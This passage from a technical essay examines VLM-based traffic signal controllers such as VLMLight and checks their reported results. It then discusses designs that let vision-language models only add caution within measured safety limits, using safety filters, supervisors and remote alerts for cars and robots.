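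The VLM can still take control away from this policy. The selector's instructions call for the emergency branch when there are special vehicles or "unusual conditions", so a miscount that made an ordinary queue look abnormal could trigger a switch.

In the emergency branch, the measurements have no effect unless the system falls back on the learned policy. The ambulance's location and the congestion on each approach come from the VLM's text. If the VLM puts the ambulance on the wrong approach, the system may give that approach a green, and the final check will approve it because the phase is allowed. A supervisor that blocks unsafe signal changes would not catch this error, because a green for the wrong approach is still safe.

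The VLM is prompted to report special vehicles "only if clearly visible", but not to report whether they are on a call. An ambulance driving back to its station with its lights off could therefore trigger the emergency branch.

### Results at three intersections

Wang and colleagues modelled three real intersections: a large crossroads in Songdo, South Korea, a smaller one in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, and a T-junction in Massy, France. Of the 30 minutes of traffic for each, they used the first 20 to train the learned policies and the last 10 for testing. The table gives average travel times in seconds for all vehicles and for emergency vehicles.

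| Controller | Songdo, all | Songdo, emergency | Yau Ma Tei, all | Yau Ma Tei, emergency | Massy, all | Massy, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30-second phases | 111.73 | 108.68 | 67.63 | 82.67 | 75.84 | 73.60 |
| MaxPressure, a fixed rule based on demand | 93.65 | 79.38 | 41.36 | 36.17 | 64.82 | 72.40 |
| Best learned policy | 86.80 | 69.74 | 38.07 | 33.17 | 57.73 | 54.80 |
| VLM's text drives every decision | 105.48 | 60.38 | 62.45 | 27.79 | 81.18 | 53.11 |
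| VLMLight | 87.14 | 49.88 | 39.80 | 13.50 | 60.84 | 45.40 |

"Best" here means the learned policy with the lowest average travel time for all vehicles at that site.

The two bottom rows are the best evidence for mode selection. When every decision relied on the VLM's text, ordinary traffic moved much more slowly than under the learned policies, and in Massy more slowly than under fixed timing. VLMLight avoided most of that slowdown by using the text only in unusual situations. It also did better for emergency vehicles, probably because it organizes the descriptions by phase before choosing a phase. When Wang and colleagues removed that step in Songdo, emergency vehicles' travel time rose by about nine seconds.

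In Songdo, emergency vehicles spent about 22 seconds almost stationary under the best learned policy and 7.48 seconds under VLMLight. In Yau Ma Tei, that time fell from 5.17 to 2.17 seconds. When the VLM's text drove every decision in Songdo, the time was 11.05 seconds.

However, the learned policies had been trained to reduce delay for traffic in general, so the improvement over them comes largely from knowing about the ambulance and giving it priority. A radio receiver and a fixed rule might achieve the same. Wang and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so the comparison doesn't show that giving an ambulance priority requires a VLM.

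### Checking the headline claims

According to the abstract of the VLMLight paper, the system performs less than 1% worse in ordinary traffic. That holds in Songdo, where average travel time was 0.4% higher than under the best learned policy. The tables imply increases of about 4.5% in Yau Ma Tei and 5.4% in Massy. The Yau Ma Tei increase is 1.73 seconds, about as large as the variation reported with the averages, so the true increase could be smaller or larger.

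The source of this loss is also unclear. VLMLight may lose time while the emergency branch is in control, or its routine policy may be slightly weaker than the best competitor. Running the routine policy without the VLM would distinguish the two explanations.

The other headline figure, a cut in emergency waiting of up to 65%, fits the Songdo result. The paper also claims reductions of over 60% in both emergency travel time and emergency waiting at all three sites, but its tables show emergency travel time falling by 28% in Songdo, 59% in Yau Ma Tei and 17% in Massy.

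The Yau Ma Tei figure needs some caution. Subtracting waiting time from travel time leaves 28 seconds of movement for emergency vehicles under the best learned policy, but only 11 under VLMLight. A well-timed green light reduces how much an ambulance brakes and crawls, which may explain some of this drop, but the same subtraction in Songdo gives a much smaller one, from 48 to 42 seconds.

The test periods also contained few emergency vehicles. Over the full 30 minutes there were 22 in Songdo, 17 in Yau Ma Tei and 7 in Massy. If they were evenly spread, the ten-minute tests had about seven, six and two. With only two vehicles, a single badly timed red light could noticeably change the average for Massy.

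Twenty-two emergency vehicles in half an hour is far more than most intersections get. When real ambulances are rarer, false reports cause a larger share of the switches to the emergency branch. The earlier invented example had fewer than two ambulances an hour, and only about 8% of the VLM's ambulance reports were right.

The simulator was favourable in other ways too. The routine policy received exact flow and occupancy, whereas real loop detectors miss cars and fail. The simulator had no pedestrians or bicycles, and no bad weather or changes in lighting to make the images harder to describe. All the tests covered single intersections, so they don't show how an emergency green at one signal affects the next.

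### What happens with a weaker VLM

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with other VLMs writing the descriptions. The table gives the average travel time of emergency vehicles in seconds, with the best learned policy for comparison.

| Source of the descriptions | Songdo | Yau Ma Tei | Massy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.06 | 13.04 | 45.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.88 | 13.50 | 45.40 |
| LLaVA-13B | 60.86 | 19.71 | 55.78 |
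| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.13 | 30.34 | 62.63 |
| LLaVA-7B | 80.45 | 27.55 | 65.97 |
| None (best learned policy) | 69.74 | 33.17 | 54.80 |

Ambulances in Songdo and Massy took longer with either of the two seven-billion-parameter models than with no VLM. The researchers suggest this is likely because the smaller models miss some emergency vehicles and give unneeded green lights to ordinary vehicles they mistake for emergency vehicles. The researchers don't report how often each error occurred.

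Missed ambulances alone probably can't explain the Songdo result. If the VLM overlooks an ambulance and reports nothing else unusual, the routine policy stays in control, and the ambulance should take about 70 seconds, as it does under a learned policy. The 76-second average suggests that the emergency branch slowed some ambulances down, perhaps by giving green to an ordinary van while a real ambulance waited on another approach, or by choosing the wrong phase for an ambulance the VLM had detected. Average travel time for all vehicles in Songdo also rose, from 87.14 to 92.68 seconds, which is consistent with unnecessary green lights.

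The choice of language model for the mode selector mattered much less. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in that role, emergency travel time in Songdo was practically unchanged at 49.81 seconds. Choosing the emergency branch is easy once the VLM's description includes "an ambulance is approaching". A designer should therefore test the VLM's ambulance reports directly, counting misses and false alarms separately, before working on a better selector.

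These models are all older, and a current small VLM may recognize ambulances much better. But the result shows that the routine branch's use of measurements doesn't limit the harm from a poor description, because the description determines when that branch is in control.

### Eleven seconds is a long way at 50 km/h

In Songdo, describing the scene took 5.12 seconds and choosing the branch took 0.75 seconds. The emergency branch then took 3.87 seconds to regroup the descriptions, 1.23 to pick a phase and 0.51 to check it. The total was 11.48 seconds on a computer with five A100 graphics processors, which ran several copies of the VLM in parallel.

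The simulated roads had a speed limit of 13.9 m/s, about 50 km/h. At that speed a car covers about 71 metres while the VLM describes the scene and about 160 metres before the full chain finishes. An ambulance shown 150 metres from the stop line in the image could already be past it when the decision arrives.

The published results probably don't include the effect of this delay. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the simulator's clock moves forward only after the system has chosen and carried out an action, so traffic stands still while the models compute. The researchers argue that the 11.48-second delay fits within the minimum green of ten seconds plus three of yellow. The next decision can therefore be ready before the signal has to change, but it is based on an image more than eleven seconds old.

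A simple formula gives the distance $d$ at which the system must detect an ambulance so that it doesn't have to slow down:

$$d = v\,(t_d + t_y + 2n)$$

In this formula, $v$ is the ambulance's speed, $t_d$ is the decision time, $t_y$ is the yellow time for the other approaches, and $n$ is the number of cars queued ahead of the ambulance, each of which adds two seconds. With no queue, VLMLight needs 13.9 × (11.48 + 3), or about 201 metres. With seven cars queued, it needs 396 metres, whereas an instant decision would need 236. The formula leaves out any minimum green that the other approaches still have to complete, so the real distances can be longer. A vehicle that far away takes up very little of a camera image.

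The delay also affects routine decisions, because the VLM and the selector run before the learned policy. That takes 5.87 seconds in Songdo, enough for a car to travel 82 metres. A deployed system could avoid this delay by running the learned policy continuously on the latest measurements, while the selector runs in parallel and interrupts only when necessary.

### Confirming the ambulance from its position

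Emergency vehicles can transmit their own position, so a traffic signal controller doesn't have to recognize them in an image. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated system that receives each emergency vehicle's planned route, position and speed as data. The system switches to a longer form of reasoning only when such a vehicle is at the intersection or has it on its route. A language model still picks every signal phase, but a misdescribed image cannot change the mode because the mode depends only on the vehicle data.

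In the paper's sample prompt, an ambulance is 276.8 metres from the stop line, travelling at 17.4 m/s, with five vehicles queued in its lane. At that speed it will arrive in 15.9 seconds. The queue needs ten seconds to clear, at two seconds per vehicle, plus three for the yellow if another approach has green. The system took an average of 4.07 seconds per step on one of the test networks. That delay would leave 11.8 seconds before the ambulance arrives, but the yellow and the queue would take 13, so the ambulance would have to slow down a little.

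On one set of traffic data from Hangzhou, emergency vehicles waited an average of 28.83 seconds, compared with 110.83 when Li and colleagues removed the emergency reasoning. On a busier set for the same network, the average was 129.67 seconds, no better than the 129.17 of MPLight, a learned policy without a language model. Each run had only six emergency vehicles. These results suggest that reliable data on an emergency vehicle's position doesn't guarantee a good decision about how to respond to it.

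The vehicle's position can also control the signal without a language model. Signal preemption, which interrupts the normal sequence for an emergency vehicle, traditionally uses two detectors. The first, at a fixed distance before the intersection, starts the interruption, and the second, just beyond the intersection, ends it. Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, explain that this fails when a queue extends past the first detector, because the ambulance gets stuck before reaching it. Systems that use infrared or sound also need a clear line of sight between the vehicle and the signal, but satellite positioning does not.

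Roy and colleagues trained a small neural network for each intersection to decide when preemption should start. Each network runs once a second, and its inputs include the emergency vehicle's distance, counts from road detectors and recent signal states. In a simulation of seven consecutive intersections in Georgia, emergency vehicles averaged 42.5 mph (68 km/h) with the networks, 34.4 mph with the traditional method and 31.4 mph with no preemption.

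The design also limits the damage from a poor prediction. Preemption starts when the vehicle is 1,000 feet (305 metres) from the stop line whatever the network predicts, so the network can start it earlier but never later. That distance is enough to clear about nine queued cars, by the formula above, if the decision is instant and the speed is 13.9 m/s. An earlier start helps only when the queue is longer than that or the ambulance is faster.

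In a third arrangement, *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an operator's written request into a priority of zero or one for each of the 16 combinations of incoming and outgoing road. A learned controller then picks the phase using these priorities and the measured queues and waiting times. If the language model doesn't respond, all 16 priorities become zero and the controller continues to use the measurements.

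This fallback handles a missing answer but not a wrong one. If the operator names the wrong road, or the language model marks the wrong entry, the list of priorities still has a valid form. Payra and colleagues note that any program that produces such a list could replace the language model. A program that fills in the list from the ambulance's transmitted position would remove both errors.

VLMLight could use the same kind of data to confirm an ambulance before it changes mode. A program would check that the position message is no more than two seconds old, that the vehicle is on a call, that its position lies on one of the approaches and that it is moving towards the stop line. The resulting rules might look like this:

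| VLM's report | Position data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Valid, on the north approach | Emergency branch for the north approach |
| No ambulance | Valid, on the north approach | Emergency branch for the north approach |
| Ambulance | Receiver working, no ambulance | Routine branch, alert to an operator |
| Ambulance | Receiver not working | Predefined fallback |

The emergency branch should take the ambulance's approach from the position data and the queues from the loops. Otherwise the choice of phase would still depend on the VLM's description, even though the mode change was based on a measurement. The second row doesn't require the VLM and the receiver to agree, because if the receiver is reliable, the mode change shouldn't be delayed until the VLM detects the ambulance.

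Under the rule in the third row, an ambulance without a compatible transmitter would get no priority even if the VLM described it correctly. In the Songdo simulation, it would wait about 22 seconds instead of 7.48. A milder response, such as extending the current green light by a few seconds, would help some of these ambulances and limit the harm from a false report.

With these rules, the VLM no longer helps handle an ambulance that transmits its position. Mode selection would still be useful for events that no instrument measures, such as a crash in the middle of the intersection or an officer directing traffic. VLMLight's results provide little evidence about these cases, because its metrics for special situations cover only emergency vehicles.

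### Replacing the description with an object detector

Another way to avoid the VLM's miscounts is to use a program trained only to find and classify vehicles. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating vision-based artificial intelligence and large language model*, used the detector YOLOv11 on images taken from above a simulated intersection. YOLOv11 outputs the type, position and confidence score of each vehicle, and these detections are added up to get the count. An engineer can compare every detection with the image, which isn't possible when a VLM gives only a total.

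The detector took about 12.3 milliseconds per image, whereas VLMLight's scene descriptions took about 5 seconds, although the hardware and images differed. On test images, the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, was 99.1% for cars and 96.5% for emergency vehicles. But the test had only 20 images, and it was easy because they came from the same simulator as the training images and the simulator drew cars in yellow and emergency vehicles in red. A detector on a real camera would also miss hidden cars, and one trained on only these two classes could not report a police officer.

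Yao and colleagues combine the detections into an urgency score for each phase:

$$U_p = \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{d_i}$$

The sum covers all vehicles that phase $p$ would serve, $d_i$ is a vehicle's distance from the stop line, and $w_i$ is its weight, set to 1 for a car and 10 for an emergency vehicle. The phase with the highest score should get green. GPT-4 receives the detections and scores and makes the final decision. If its answer is invalid or breaks a timing limit, a learned policy decides instead.

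The weight doesn't guarantee priority for an ambulance. Suppose three cars are waiting 8, 15 and 23 metres from the stop line on the east approach, which gives the eastern phase a score of 1/8 + 1/15 + 1/23, or about 0.235. An ambulance alone on the north approach gives its phase a higher score only when it is within about 43 metres of the line, or about three seconds away at 13.9 m/s. A designer who wants an earlier green would have to raise the weight or add a separate rule for ambulances.

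In simulation at a four-way intersection, the system still reduced the average delay for emergency vehicles to 13.42 seconds, from 34.62 with the learned policy alone. Ordinary cars also waited less, 15.87 seconds instead of 18.56. Another system with GPT-4, which used lane occupancy instead of vehicle positions, had an emergency vehicle delay of 21.56 seconds. The two systems also used different priority rules, so using vehicle positions may not explain the whole difference.

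Computing time remains a serious obstacle. With GPT-4, each decision took 32.6 seconds, but the system was supposed to decide every five seconds. Simulating one hour of traffic took more than four hours. The detector accounts for almost none of this time, so replacing the VLM with a faster source of counts doesn't help much if a large language model still has to process the counts.

Smaller language models were faster but controlled the signals badly. Yao and colleagues tested 18 models at a three-way intersection without emergency vehicles. All five that took less than five seconds per decision produced average waits of more than 70 seconds, compared with 14.79 seconds for fixed timing and 7.54 seconds for the learned policy alone. GPT-4 averaged 7.14 seconds, only slightly better than the learned policy. All the models used the same detector and urgency score, so accurate counts did not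 prevent poor decisions.

The comparison doesn't include a rule that gives green to the phase with the highest urgency score, subject to the usual minimum and maximum green times. A few lines of code could apply this rule almost instantly. Until somebody shows that GPT-4 does better, there is little reason to put a language model between the detector and the signal.

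## Letting the model add caution within limits set by measurements

A mode selector that relies on a VLM can bring in the wrong controller because of one wrong description. The VLM can do less damage if its reports may change an action in only one direction. Under this one-way rule, the VLM may slow a machine, stop it or widen the distance it keeps from other things, but it may never relax a limit that a program has computed from the sensor state. For speed, the rule is

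$$v_{\text{allowed}} = \min(v_{\text{measured}},\ v_{\text{model}})$$

where $v_{\text{measured}}$ is the highest speed that the measurements permit and $v_{\text{model}}$ is the highest speed that the VLM's report permits.

Suppose a car's range sensor measures a gap of 25 metres to a stationary obstacle, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. It can stop within the gap if

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} \le 25$$

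The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. The highest speed that satisfies the condition is about 13.5 m/s, or 49 km/h. The caps in this table are invented.

| VLM's report | Cap from the report | Allowed speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Road clear" | none | 13.5 m/s | 25 m |
| "Safe to drive at 20 m/s" | 20 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 25 m |
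| "Child near the kerb" | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 5 m |
| "Cannot tell" | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 10.4 m |

A false "road clear" from the model doesn't change the speed limit, but its report about the child lowers the limit from 13.5 m/s to 5 m/s. If the child stepped out 8 metres ahead, a car travelling at 13.5 m/s would cover most of that distance before the brakes acted and hit the child at about 13 m/s. At 5 m/s, it would stop with 3 metres to spare.

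The VLM should only choose a claim from a fixed list, and a program should look up the speed cap for that claim. Engineers can then measure how often the model chooses each claim wrongly. If the model wrote the speed cap itself, they would have to test every number it might produce.

The measured limit must also allow for sensor error. If the true gap could be 2 metres shorter than the 25-metre reading, the program should calculate with 23 metres, which lowers the limit to 12.9 m/s.

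A vehicle braking gently at 2 m/s² takes about four seconds and 39 metres to slow from 13.5 to 5 m/s, so the VLM has to report the child early. The program should slow to the VLM's speed cap at a limited braking rate and brake harder only when the measured limit requires it.

### How a safety filter corrects an action

A robot arm can move in many directions, so a single speed limit is too crude for it. A safety filter instead makes only the smallest change to the proposed action needed to make it safe. In this example, the tool at the end of an arm is 0.5 metres from an obstacle.

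1. The designer writes a function $h(x)$ of the measured state $x$ that is zero or positive whenever the state is safe. Here $h(x) = d - d_{\min}$, where $d$ is the measured distance and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. If $d_{\min}$ is 0.1 metres, $h$ is 0.4 metres.
2. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall. A common condition is $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$, where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the tool may now approach at up to 0.4 m/s, but at only 0.1 m/s once $h$ is down to 0.1 metres.
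3. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

If the robot's policy proposes moving at 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.4 m/s and keeps the sideways speed. It would not change a proposed approach speed of 0.2 m/s.

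The condition implies that $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ can approach zero without becoming negative. Control engineers call $h$ a control barrier function if there is always an available action that satisfies the condition.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places filters like this in a fast loop and VLM monitors in a slower one that runs at about 1 Hz. A car at 13.5 m/s travels 13.5 metres between VLM reports, so the fast loop has to handle sudden hazards without the VLM.

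### Where a measurement error enters

The guarantee holds for the state the filter receives, which may differ from the true state. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.1 metres, the filter lets the tool approach until the measured distance is almost 0.1 metres and the tool is practically touching the obstacle. The filter registers no violation because the $h$ it computes stays positive.

A late reading has a similar effect. At 0.4 m/s, a distance measured 0.2 seconds ago is 8 centimetres too large. The designer can subtract the largest likely error from $d$ before computing $h$, but this doesn't help with an obstacle the sensor never detected.

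*VLSA* (2025), which adds a filter to a VLA, identifies the gap between raw images and precise geometric states as one of two main difficulties. A VLM's description doesn't close that gap, because "the cup is near the gripper" doesn't tell the filter how far away the cup is. The position has to come from an instrument such as a depth camera or a laser scanner.

Letting the VLM change $d_{\min}$ is more useful. If it reports a hand, the program could raise $d_{\min}$ from 0.1 to 0.3 metres, which halves the permitted approach speed at a distance of 0.5 metres. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions for semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is.

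Suddenly widening the margin can force the arm to back into something behind it. If the tool is already 0.2 metres from the hand when the report arrives, $h$ drops to −0.1 and the condition requires the tool to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the robot retreats or holds still, and that decision may depend on a sensor that covers the space behind the arm.

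Sometimes no available action meets every limit. The filter equation in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLA safety, includes a slack variable, which lets the program exceed a limit somewhat so that it can still find an action. A limit with slack is no longer strict, so under the one-way rule it would make sense to allow slack only on the extra 0.2 metres that came from the VLM and none on the measured minimum of 0.1 metres.

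A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that repeated small corrections can hold a robot at the edge of an obstacle without giving it a way around. Its method keeps the safety limit strict and favors actions that lead past the obstacle and back to the task. If the VLM widens the safety margin, this blockage becomes more likely because the robot has less free space.

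### When the last report is two seconds old

A hand can enter the workspace just after the VLM has reported "no hand". Until the next report, a program that treats the last one as current will use too small a margin. The program can instead make the margin depend on the VLM's last report and on its age $\tau$:

$$m(\tau) = m_{\text{object}} + p(\tau)\,(m_{\text{person}} - m_{\text{object}}), \qquad p(\tau) = p_0 + (p_r - p_0)\,e^{-\tau/T}$$

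Here $p$ is the assumed probability that the obstacle is a person. It starts at $p_r$ after a report and gradually returns to a cautious default, $p_0$, at a speed set by $T$. For example, the margin might be 0.1 metres for objects and 0.3 metres for people, with a $p_0$ of 0.8 and a $T$ of one second. If a report of "no hand" sets $p_r$ to 0.1, the margin starts at 0.12 metres and grows to 0.21 metres after one second and 0.24 after two.

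A report's age has to be measured from when the camera took the picture. If the VLM takes half a second to answer, the report is half a second old when it arrives, and the margin should already be about 0.18 metres.

The same formula also shrinks the margin from 0.30 metres towards 0.26 after the VLM reports a hand, even though nobody has confirmed that the hand has gone. A strict one-way rule would keep the margin at 0.30 metres until a sensor shows that the space is empty.

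What counts as the measured limit determines whether "no hand" may reduce the margin. If the limit is 0.1 metres, the VLM can only add to it, but a person whom the VLM overlooks gets little more than the margin for a box. If the designer assumes that any obstacle might be a person, the limit is 0.3 metres and the VLM cannot add anything. In a cramped workspace the larger margin may block every path, which puts pressure on the designer to choose the smaller one. A person's protection then depends on the VLM, even though the formula still looks like a rule that only adds caution.

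If the obstacle's position and the VLM's picture both come from one camera, a smear on the lens can hide a hand from both the position measurement and the VLM. Checking the age of the VLM's report doesn't catch this, because the VLM keeps producing new reports of "no hand".

### A driving observer with frequent false alarms

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a VLM once or twice a second alongside a car's normal driving system. The VLM receives five frames covering five seconds and answers "Normal" or "Anomaly". An "Anomaly" answer would hand control to a fail-safe system. The VLM never steers, so it can only add caution, although its only way to do that is the drastic step of handing over control.

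The researchers tested Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on clips from a British hazard perception test for learner drivers. They stored the model's weights at three levels of precision.

| Version | Hazards caught | False alarms in normal windows | Alarms that were right | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 51 of 66 | 84 of 180 | 37.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 50 of 66 | 81 of 180 | 38.2% | 0.787 s |
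| 4-bit (NF4) | 7 of 66 | 18 of 180 | 28.0% | 0.436 s |

The 16-bit version missed 15 hazards and raised an alarm in 47% of the normal windows. With a new window every two seconds, that rate would mean 840 false handoffs an hour. Ordinary driving is probably less eventful than test clips chosen to contain hazards, but even a 1% rate would mean 18 an hour.

Runwal and colleagues set two targets for the model: at least 80% of its alarms should be right, and it should catch at least 90% of hazards. They conclude that it meets the first target, based on a test with still images of damaged and undamaged roads in which 82.8% of its alarms were right.

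The false-alarm rate on the still images was 38%, only somewhat lower than on video. The alarms were mostly right because 79% of the images showed damage. If only 27% had shown hazards, as in the video test, and the error rates had stayed the same, only about 31% of the alarms would have been right. On a real road, where hazards are rarer still, that share would be even lower.

The still-image tests were also misleading about the 4-bit version, which scored best on them but missed 59 of 66 hazards on video. An engineer who compresses a VLM to make it faster has to repeat the safety tests on the compressed model, using the kind of input it will receive on the road.

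To reduce false alarms, the researchers suggest requiring several positive answers in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate from 47% to 10%, but the chance of three correct detections in a row would be only 46%. Successive windows share three of their five seconds, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Waiting for two more windows would also take four seconds, or 54 metres of travel at 13.5 m/s.

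The test used recorded material only, and the car that was to carry the observer never performed the handoff.

### Fewer alarms from a narrower question

In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026) got far fewer false alarms by checking only whether the car was in a road work zone. An object detector looks for signs, barriers, construction vehicles and workers. When the detector's confidence is high enough, the system also runs CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, in this case "active construction site".

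The program then smooths the combined score $C$ over time:

$$\bar{C}_t = 0.3\,C_t + 0.7\,\bar{C}_{t-1}$$

The smoothed score must reach 0.70 to switch the work-zone state on and fall to 0.45 to switch it off, which prevents flicker around a single threshold. The whole system produced 2.6 false positives an hour, 84.6% fewer than the detector alone.

Smoothing adds little delay in this system because it processes about 15 frames a second. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 0.9, the smoothed score passes 0.70 at the fifth frame, after about a third of a second. With a VLM that answers once a second, the same rise would take about five seconds.

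The system also reads temporary speed limits, which digital maps often lack. These limits would fit the one-way rule well. In 35 minutes of driving, the system missed nearly half of the signs but misread none, and it reported one sign that wasn't there. A missed sign leaves the car at its previous limit. Reading the signs is therefore a weak safeguard for the workers, but a program could add it without making the car less safe in other respects.

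### A high safety score during a crash

A VLM's caution may also fail when the car most needs it. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to rate driving scenes from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal), based on a front camera image and the car's speed. They used the ratings as training data for a driving policy in a simulator, and the VLM took no part in the driving.

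The ratings generally fell as the simulator's measure of risk rose. But above a risk of 0.9, when a collision was imminent or had already happened, the rating sometimes stayed high. The researchers say this happened because the model was poor at recognizing accidents without special training, and because the few collisions in the data were often unusual, such as another car hitting the vehicle from behind, outside the front camera's view.

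Their correction has the same form as the speed rule:

$$\alpha = \min(\alpha_{\text{VLM}},\ 0.4) \quad \text{when the simulator's risk exceeds } 0.9$$

The cap of 0.4 is surprisingly mild. On the scale in the VLM's prompt, 0.4 is the rating for a yellow light or a car ahead that is slowing quickly, and an imminent crash should get 0.1 or less. The correction works only because the simulator supplies a risk value that doesn't come from the VLM. A real car would need to estimate that risk from range and speed.

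Adding the VLM's ratings to training lowered the average safety cost in all six groups of driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road. The variation between runs was often as large as the improvement. The policy also reached its destination in only 1% to 52% of episodes, depending on the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a car that completes its journeys would perform.

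Two of the questions in the rating prompt were whether something less than two metres away blocks the view and whether the car ahead is closer than ten metres. A range sensor can check both more reliably than the VLM can. In a deployed system, those checks belong in $v_{\text{measured}}$, which leaves the VLM with questions such as whether a child is playing near the road.

### Monitors and supervisors

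Engineers separated complicated controllers from simple safeguards long before VLMs existed. The roadside cabinet that houses a traffic signal controller commonly also contains a conflict monitor. This device checks the voltages on the wires to the lamps, and if two conflicting directions have green at once, it overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing. It needs no information about traffic or the cause of the fault. Because it checks the output to the lamps, it can catch a wiring fault that a check of the controller's commands would miss.

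A supervisor intervenes earlier, after a controller requests a phase but before the lights change. Illésová and Novák (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization for Emergency-Priority Traffic Signal Control*, simulated three intersections at which every controller could only request a phase. The supervisor allowed a change once the current green had lasted four time steps, and it inserted one step of red in all directions before the next green. If a controller requested green for the side street two steps into the main road's green, the main road would stay green for two more steps, all directions would be red for one step, and then the side street would turn green.

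The researchers used the same supervisor for every controller, from fixed timing to optimization on a simulated quantum computer. A VLM's requests could also go through this supervisor. At the intersection with the seven waiting cars, the one-way rule could let the VLM lengthen the all-red interval by up to three seconds when it reports somebody still on the crossing, but never shorten it.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applies a related pattern, the Simplex architecture, to a VLA that drives a simulated car. In this architecture, a complex controller drives unless a monitor detects unacceptable behaviour, in which case a simpler, conservative controller takes over. In this paper, the monitor compares the VLA's predicted path with the current navigation command.

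The fallback was a rule-based planner that had a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. On a real road it would have only sensor readings, so its results in simulation may overstate how safe a takeover is. The designer also needs a condition for giving control back, which should be based on measurements too. If the VLM's "all clear" were enough, a false report could relax a limit.

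### Alerting a person

The mildest way for a VLM to add caution is to have a person alerted who can check the scene. In *Context is king*, Nefedov (2026), who runs autonomous delivery at Avride, describes how the company's sidewalk robots use a VLM this way. The robots drive themselves with onboard sensors and models. Every few seconds, each robot sends a camera snapshot, with faces and licence plates blurred, to a VLM in the cloud. If the VLM flags a situation on its list, the system alerts a remote assistant, who can check the live video.

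The company wants to catch situations that depend on context, such as an active crime scene or wet cement that looks like ordinary pavement. A range sensor would register the cement as a flat surface. The VLM doesn't drive the robot, because a cloud model would add delay and make the robot depend on its network connection.

Nefedov gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the article shows that a company runs this arrangement on hundreds of robots but not how well the arrangement works. The number of assistants needed depends on the false-alarm rate. If 300 robots each sent a snapshot every five seconds, the VLM would judge 216,000 pictures an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 216 needless alerts an hour. At half a minute per alert, handling them would take about two full-time assistants. At a rate of 1%, it would take eighteen.

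The robot also keeps moving until the assistant reacts. If the snapshot shows cement three metres ahead, a robot at walking pace will drive into it long before anybody opens the video. The robot could slow down automatically while the alert is open, if its own sensors show that slowing is safe.

### Where the rule stops helping

The one-way rule prevents the VLM from raising a measured limit, but it doesn't correct a limit that is already wrong. Suppose the range sensor misses a lorry parked 25 metres ahead and measures a free gap of 60 metres. The speed limit rises from 13.5 to about 22 m/s. The VLM's cap can still slow the car if the VLM reports the lorry, but if it reports a clear road, the car drives towards the lorry at a speed from which it needs 60 metres to stop.

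Shared errors reduce the benefit here too. If the sensor misses 2% of hazards and the VLM misses 23%, as the 16-bit driving observer did, about 0.5% of hazards get past both when their errors are independent. That rises to 2% if the VLM also misses every hazard that the sensor misses.

Too many false alarms also defeat the rule, because they keep the limit low most of the time. In one test, a VLM's constant stopping cut the number of goals reached from 23 to 8 out of 25. People tend to switch off or ignore a safeguard like that.

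The VLM can be allowed more mistakes if the car's response is milder. Driving at 5 m/s instead of 13.5 m/s for five seconds delays the car by about three seconds, not counting braking and accelerating. A few such delays an hour would hardly matter, but the same number of full stops on a busy road would be unacceptable. The designer could therefore let the VLM slow the car on its own but require a second source, such as a radar echo or an operator's confirmation, before the car stops.

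Stopping can also cause harm. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table will keep pressing it. Runwal and colleagues classified the hazards of their observer under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which grades the required rigour from A to D. They graded a missed hazard D, the strictest level, and a needless handoff B.

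"Caution" therefore needs a definition based on measurements for each situation. The map can show where a car must not stop, and a force sensor can show whether an arm should release before it holds still. Before the car brakes hard because of a VLM's report, a program should check the distance to the vehicle behind. If the car brakes to a stop from 13.5 m/s at 5 m/s², a driver behind who is travelling at the same speed, reacts one second later and brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 13.5 metres. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead and the driver behind still brakes at 5 m/s², a gap of less than two metres is enough.

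## When measurements are missing, late or wrong

A sensor state contains only the quantities someone chose to measure, and only while the instruments and their connections work. A loop count does not show a lorry unloading just past the stop line or a queue that extends back past the entry loop, though both would be obvious in a camera image.

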